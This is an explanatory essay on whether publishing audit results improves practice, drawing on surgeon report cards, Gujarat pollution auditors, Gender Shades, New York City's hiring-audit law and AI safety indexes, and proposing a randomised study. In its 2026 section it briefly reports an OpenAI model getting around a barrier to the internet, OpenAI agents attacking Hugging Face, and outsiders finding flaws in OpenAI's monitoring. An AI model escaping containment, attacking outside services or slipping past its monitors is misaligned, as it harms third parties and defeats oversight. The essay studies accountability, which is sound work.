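In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards showing how many patients died after heart bypass surgery at each hospital or under each surgeon. The cards adjusted for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon can often see that a patient is frailer than the records suggest.

Suppose a surgeon has 80 routine patients with a 2% chance of dying and 20 very sick ones with a 10% chance. If she operates on all 100, she can expect 3.6 deaths, a rate of 3.6%. If she turns away ten of the very sick ones, she can expect 2.6 deaths among the other 90, and her published death rate falls to 2.9%. But if the ten she turned away receive a less effective treatment and 15% of them die, total deaths among the original 100 rise from 3.6 to 4.1.

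Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, found that this kind of avoidance did happen. They used national records of elderly patients with heart disease to compare the two states with others that had no report cards. They followed patients who might have needed surgery as well as those who received it, so hospitals could not improve the results by refusing to operate. According to a summary in the University of Bristol's *Is more information better?*, hospitals performed fewer bypass operations on severely ill patients and gave them less effective treatments that the cards did not cover.

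The cards also helped by improving the matching of patients with hospitals. On balance, however, Dranove and colleagues found that the cards led to greater use of medical resources and worse health, particularly for sicker patients, and concluded that they made patients worse off, at least in the short run. Patients might have fared better later if surgeons improved or the states found better ways to adjust for illness.

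Keeping the results private might have prevented the harmful patient selection but also the improvement in quality. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) concludes from this study and another that report cards improved quality and changed which patients surgeons accepted only when the public could see them.

### Paying auditors to tell the truth

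Published results can mislead readers if the person who measures them works for the firm. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting factories must have a private auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that tested what would happen if factories lost that control.

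The experiment covered 473 factories. Researchers chose about half of them at random for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund, so the factory could not offer more money for a better result.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of factories soon after the audit and repeated some of the measurements.
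- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to those of the engineers.

Under the old system, auditors chosen by the factories reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). Repeat measurements, or back-checks, showed that the true figure was 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, much as Los Angeles restaurant scores had gathered at 90. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit.

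A separate survey at the end measured emissions from both groups of factories. Pollution from those in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower, or about a fifth of the typical variation between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Chance alone determined which factories were in which group, so Duflo and colleagues could be confident that the new system caused the reduction.

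This experiment tested auditors' incentives, not publication. Auditors in both groups reported to the regulator, and nobody gave the new reports to customers or newspapers. Factories probably cleaned up because the regulator now had figures it could believe and could punish them, or even close them. Random assignment, central payment and back-checks were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

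The Gujarat study gives good support to the idea, which California's advisers raised, of assigning auditors to AI developers. The study of audits at clothing and other factories found that who paid the auditor had only a small effect, but it had no independent measurements like those the engineers took in Gujarat.

In a back-check on an AI developer, a second team might repeat a random fifth of the auditor's tests. This would be harder than measuring smoke, which has agreed instruments and a legal limit. Two competent teams can get different results from the same model, so a regulator would need to know how much disagreement is normal before it could penalise an auditor for inaccuracy. Assigning auditors at random would also achieve little if only two or three organisations could do the work.

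### What publication needs, and whether AI has it

The studies suggest four conditions under which publication improves practice.

| Condition | Evidence from other industries | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody reacts in a way that costs the firm money | Diners chose A restaurants; employers feared their workers | Partly: large customers and staff could, but most victims of a disaster would be neither |
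| Somebody other than the firm measures the result | County and federal inspectors did, with some leniency | Seldom: developers run and report most of their own tests |
| The firm cannot choose what counts towards its score | The county inspected every restaurant; surgeons could turn patients away | No: developers choose many of their tests and can keep a model internal |
| The result appears where people make decisions | Window cards, review pages and financial reports | Rarely: system cards are long and technical |

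Employees may be the most promising audience for published results. Skilled AI researchers are scarce and can move to a competitor, so a developer has reason to fear their reaction to bad publicity, as employers regulated by OSHA did. The parallel is imperfect because a dangerous machine threatens the people who work beside it, while most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the company. Another difference is that AI staff may own shares that would lose value in a scandal.

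The third condition is the furthest from being met. A law could require a fixed set of tests on every model above a certain size, including internal ones, and have an outsider run them. This would make it harder for developers to avoid a bad score, though they could still train their models to do well on the tests. A pass mark would create another temptation, because a company just below it would gain a great deal from a slightly higher score.

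The small number of AI developers also weakens the effect of publication. OSHA's press releases were powerful because each one could influence many other workplaces, but if there are ten leading developers, publicity about one can deter at most nine others. Having so few developers also leaves researchers without a good comparison group. The laws in California, New York and the EU cover many of the same companies, so AI has no equivalent of Orange County, where researchers could see what happened without grades.

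The effect of publication is even harder to measure when disasters are rare. Los Angeles County had between 309 and 431 hospital admissions for foodborne illness a year, which was still too few to settle whether the grades helped. Ho and colleagues began their reanalysis after they planned a randomised trial of grades in Seattle and the surrounding county and found that hospital admissions varied too much to detect even a 20% fall reliably.

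Suppose publication turned all ten developers from careless to careful, which in the earlier illustration cuts each one's yearly chance of a disaster from 2% to 0.2%. The chance of five years without a disaster at any of them would rise from 36% to 90%. Someone who initially thought it 50% likely that publication had worked should be only 71% confident after five years without a disaster. In restaurants, an effect this large would be obvious within months.

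Researchers could instead count something common, such as the flaws that outside testers find in developers' safeguards. A falling count would be good evidence of better practice only if the testers chose which safeguards to attack and tried equally hard each time. If developers chose, they could offer only their strongest safeguards, much as surgeons chose the healthier patients.

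## Does publishing results change AI developers' behaviour?

Outside researchers have run one such repeated test on commercial AI products, which is still the best-known evidence that a published audit can change what AI companies sell. They tested software that labels photographed faces as male or female, which is much simpler than today's large models. Later cases are closer to the safety practices of leading developers, but researchers measured them less well.

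To show that publication changed a developer's behaviour, a study needs to establish what was published, what the developer did next, and what it would probably have done anyway. It also needs to distinguish changes in safety practices from changes in what the company discloses about them.

### Gender Shades and the companies it named

In May 2017, Gender Shades, an audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested face-analysis software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++. The test photographs showed members of parliament, with fairly even numbers of men and women and of people with lighter and darker skin. The researchers sent the companies the results in December 2017 and published them, with the companies' names, in February 2018.

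In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos. The gap in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest error rates among the groups tested. In 2018, all five companies' software had its highest error rate for darker-skinned women and its lowest for lighter-skinned men.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
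|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |

The follow-up audit found that the products had improved, so readers do not have to rely on the companies' own figures. This matters for IBM, which ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while the audit found 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers that its software gave with more than 99% confidence.

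IBM and Microsoft also referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, so timing is not the only evidence of a link. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody had tested those two in 2017 and they might have improved just as much from a worse start. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that they cannot say how fast the companies not named in Gender Shades were improving.

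The effect of the publicity is also unclear. IBM released a new version 66 days after the researchers privately sent it the results, and Buolamwini could include IBM's updated figures when she presented the study in February. IBM must therefore have started work before the public heard of the problem. It knew the results would be published, which may have sped up the work, but it might also have fixed the problem simply because the researchers had pointed it out.

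The improvement was also narrow. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African-American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. A company can do much better on a test after its poor results are published and still have the same kind of fault on other tasks.

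Gender Shades was easier to check than audits of safety practices are, because anyone could buy access to the software and run the photographs through it again. Customers cannot test a developer's internal monitoring or its procedure for approving a release in this way.

### New York City's audit law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have the tools independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tools.

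The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most. If a tool passes 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American employment regulators use 0.8 as a rule of thumb and may look for discrimination when the ratio is lower. The city's law sets no minimum and relies instead on job seekers avoiding unfair tools and employers fearing the consequences of a bad ratio.

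For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for audits and notices to candidates from 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They and the researchers found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

The study does not conclude that the other employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer can avoid coverage by deciding that an interview counts for slightly more than the software's score, even if another employer using the same software is covered. Outsiders cannot see how an employer weighs the two. The study calls this situation *null compliance*, in which a missing audit may mean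 that the employer is hiding something, uses no such tool, or has decided the law does not apply.

Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but, to comply with the law, did not use them for jobs in New York City. That employer did change its behaviour, but only by avoiding the tools there, so nobody learns whether they are fair.

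The audits that employers posted looked suspiciously good, with only nine of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), some auditors said that many of the tools on sale, perhaps most, fail the 0.8 rule of thumb. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because a tool fails if a single group falls below 0.8. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios in two categories before the students began their search.

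Employers have a financial reason to behave this way. The city can fine them up to $1,500 a day for a violation, or $547,500 over a year, but a discrimination suit can cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help the plaintiff. Under the law, not publishing is therefore cheaper for the employers whose audits would be most informative.

*Null Compliance* is limited because its sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, and the students looked only a few months after the law took effect. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later analysed 116 public audits and judged them incomplete as evaluations of bias. The increase from 18 to 116 does not show that compliance grew, because the later researchers searched for every public audit instead of sampling employers. Neither study has figures from before the law, so neither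 can show whether hiring tools in the city became fairer.

### What the state's auditors found

The city's enforcement was weak enough to explain much of this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection covering July 2023 to June 2025. The department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 possible violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

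The department had received very few complaints, but National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) notes that the department had not checked whether its system was recording them. A rejected applicant would also have had trouble knowing there was anything to complain about.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained a more combative commissioner and a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, and lists the hiring law among the rules the department enforces. The results so far therefore come from a publication duty that was hardly enforced, and stricter enforcement might work better. Even then, employers could still decide whether the law applies to them. California's SB 53 gives developers less room to do this,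 because its main threshold is the computing power used in training.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Two indexes grade AI developers themselves. One is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities. It scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their large models, such as the wages they pay data labelers.

| Round | Companies | Indicators | Average score |
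|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 100 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The same 100 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 100, revised, with new ones on acquiring data, use of the models and monitoring | About 40 |

The 21-point rise in the second round is partly due to a change in method. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, while in 2024 they asked the companies, which know better where their own documents are, to submit reports. But while being rated, the companies also released previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. This is fairly direct evidence that a rating can increase disclosure.

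A higher disclosure score is not evidence of better practice, because a company that discloses very low wages for data workers earns the same point as one that discloses generous wages.

Zhu describes transparency on the index as improving at first and then declining. The averages follow that pattern, but the third round changed both the questions and the companies. xAI and Midjourney, the two lowest scorers in 2025, had 14 points each. Without them the average would have been about 45, so they account for roughly 5 of the 18 points lost. The other 13 could come from harder indicators or from companies disclosing less, and the averages cannot show how much is due to each. A clean comparison would use only the companies and indicators that appear in both rounds.

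### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closer to measuring practices. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology. For the fourth edition, published in July 2026, a panel of seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. They used evidence up to 3 June, so the grades do not reflect that summer's attack on Hugging Face.

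| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer 2026 score (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Of the eight companies graded in both editions, one went up, four went down and three kept the same grade. Some of these changes are tiny. OpenAI fell 0.02 short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, and Meta cleared the boundary for a D+ by the same margin. Assuming all seven experts graded all six areas and every grade counted equally, OpenAI would have kept its C+ if three or four of the 42 grades had been one step higher.

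The questions changed much less than in the transparency index. The institute kept 35 indicators and added two, on how companies respond to major incidents and on military use. Both are in the current harms area, which now has nine indicators. With equal weights, a company that would otherwise have earned a B− in that area could lose about 0.1 from its overall score by scoring zero on both new indicators, though the experts could choose their own weights. That could lower the letter grade of a company near a boundary, but it is too little to explain the drops for xAI and DeepSeek, which must have lost at least 0.35 and 0.53 points, because a D starts at 1.0. Either the panel saw worse practices at those companies or it had become stricter.

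Some indicators measure openness or public positions rather than safety practices. Companies get credit for answering the institute's own survey, which five of the nine did, and for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, so a developer could improve its grade slightly without doing any testing.

Meta's rise is the most obvious possible effect of the ratings. The Future of Life Institute credits the company with a more detailed safety framework and rewards for people who report flaws relevant to catastrophic risks. But Meta was one of five companies that published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the US and the EU approached, and the institute's index does not attribute any of the progress it lists to its earlier grades. Anthropic attributed the largest revision of its framework to experience and the competitive environment, and did not mention a rating.

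Companies may not like to credit a critic, so their silence is weak evidence that publication had no effect. Still, IBM and Microsoft credited Gender Shades in 2018. It identified a specific, measured fault for each company, which engineers could work on. A general safety grade such as a C+ is harder to act on, although the institute also makes recommendations to each company, for example that OpenAI should assess the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use.

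Repeated grading also did not stop Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta from weakening or dropping promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. The panel criticised all four for this, but Anthropic kept its C+ because it did relatively well in other areas. The four might have retreated further without the index, but a bad mark in one area was evidently too small a penalty to deter them.

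### Which came first in 2026?

Outsiders examined developers' practices more closely in 2026 than in any earlier year, and the order of events gives some idea of what led the companies to change their behaviour.

| What somebody found | What the developer did | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model got around a barrier to the internet | Paused the model, added safeguards and put it back to work | 20 July, several weeks after the pause |
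| METR and Redwood found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring | Reported that it had patched every flaw | 22 October, after OpenAI had told the reviewers of the patches |
| SecureBio found that an early GPT-6.2 Astra hardly ever refused certain requests with its classifiers off | Supplied a version that refused them | From 17 November, after the repair |
| OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face | Anthropic, a rival, began searching its own test records on 23 July | 21 July, before Anthropic's search |

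In the first three cases, OpenAI learned of the problem from its own staff or from outsiders with access and dealt with it before the public knew, so publication cannot have directly caused the repair. The Hugging Face attack is harder to interpret. When METR and Redwood published their investigation on 26 August, the public had known of OpenAI's role for more than a month. Any pause or safeguard that OpenAI introduced in those weeks could have been a response to publicity about the attack, but not to the investigators' published findings.

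Expected publication may still have played a part. SecureBio was going to report its results, and OpenAI probably did not want them to describe an unrepaired model. IBM was in the same position in early 2018. A developer that knows a finding will be published has a reason to fix the problem first, but it might have fixed the problem anyway. The repair would come before the report in either case, so the dates alone cannot establish whether expected publication made a difference.

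OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, which is the clearest example from 2026 of publication changing practice. However, OpenAI had published an account of an accident, not the result of an audit, and the account changed practice at a company other than the one it described. Press releases about heavily fined American employers similarly improved safety at other workplaces.

### Other reasons why developers change

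Published results compete with at least four other explanations. Each of them would leave a somewhat different pattern behind.

| Main cause | Pattern to expect | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Published results | Named companies repair the named fault sooner than similar companies that nobody named | Microsoft, IBM and Megvii after Gender Shades |
| An incident | Changes start at the company concerned, often before any outside report | OpenAI's pause of its long-running model |
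| Law or government orders | All the companies covered change at about the same time, in the respects that the law mentions | Fuller safety frameworks as deadlines approached |
| Competition | Companies copy a rival's change, whether it makes them safer or less safe | Anthropic making its promise to pause depend on its lead |
| Staff pressure | Changes follow objections inside the company, which outsiders may never hear about | OpenAI giving up its lifelong non-disparagement demand in 2024 |

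The last example shows how hard these are to separate, since the employee's refusal to sign and the press coverage might each have been insufficient on its own.

A government order can also have a much larger effect than any rating. In June 2026, one such order led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. The withdrawal came a month before the new safety grades, so a researcher who knew only the timing could easily attribute it to the grades instead of the order.

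The effects of competition are particularly easy to mistake for effects of publication. Gender Shades named three companies that sold similar products, and once one improved, the others had a commercial reason to match it. Publication started that process, but competition may have driven the later improvements. Staff pressure can work in the same way when a published audit gives employees an argument to use with their managers. Researchers need to ask whether competition or staff pressure would have influenced a company without publication.

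### A study that could separate them

Researchers could separate the effect of publication from the rest by choosing at random which findings to publish. Suppose ten developers agree, or the law requires them, to let one team of outside testers attack their safeguards. The study would have five steps:

1. The testers find 40 flaws of moderate seriousness at each developer, using methods that they choose themselves.
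2. They report all 40 to the developer on the same day.
3. A random draw puts 20 of them on a list for publication after 90 days, and the other 20 stay confidential for 18 months. The developer learns which are which at once.
4. After six months, a second team that does not know the result of the draw tries to exploit every flaw again, with fresh variations of each attack.
5. The researchers compare the shares of published and confidential flaws that the developer has really repaired.

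An accident, a new law, a rival's product or a petition by employees would raise or lower the repair rates for both halves of a developer's list equally, so the difference between them would stay roughly the same. The second team's attacks also distinguish changes in practice from disclosure, because a developer that only announced a repair, or blocked only the exact attack in the report, would get no credit.

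If developers repair 60% of the confidential flaws and 75% of the published ones, the difference is 15 percentage points. With *n* flaws in each group, its standard error is

√(0.60 × 0.40/*n* + 0.75 × 0.25/*n*).

Across ten developers, *n* is 200 and the standard error is about 4.6 points, so chance would seldom produce a difference of 15 points. With only five flaws from each developer, *n* would be 25 and the standard error 13 points, and the study would probably be inconclusive. These figures treat the flaws as independent. If one repair often removes several flaws, the testers would need to find more flaws.

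Even a clear difference in repair rates might not mean that publication made anyone safer, since a developer might move its engineers from the confidential flaws to the published ones. At the rates above, it would repair 15 of its 20 published flaws and 12 of its 20 confidential ones, or 27 in all. If it would have repaired 27 without any publication, publication only changed the order of the work.

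To find out whether the total rises, researchers would have to compare whole companies, for example by publishing results for five of ten developers, chosen at random, and keeping the rest confidential. The strongest possible result would be for all five companies in the published group to improve more than every company in the other group. Chance alone would produce that once in 252 draws, because there are 252 ways to choose five companies from ten. A more mixed result would be hard to interpret. The companies would also be watching one another, as Anthropic was in July 2026. If a developer in the confidential group repaired its own systems after reading about a rival's, publication would look less effective than it was.

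The study could not cover the most dangerous flaws, because nobody should publish a working method for getting an AI model to help with a biological weapon. The testers could report that such a flaw existed without describing the method, but readers might then react less strongly. Results for moderate flaws might therefore not apply to serious ones, which a developer may fix immediately whether or not anyone outside the company will hear of them.
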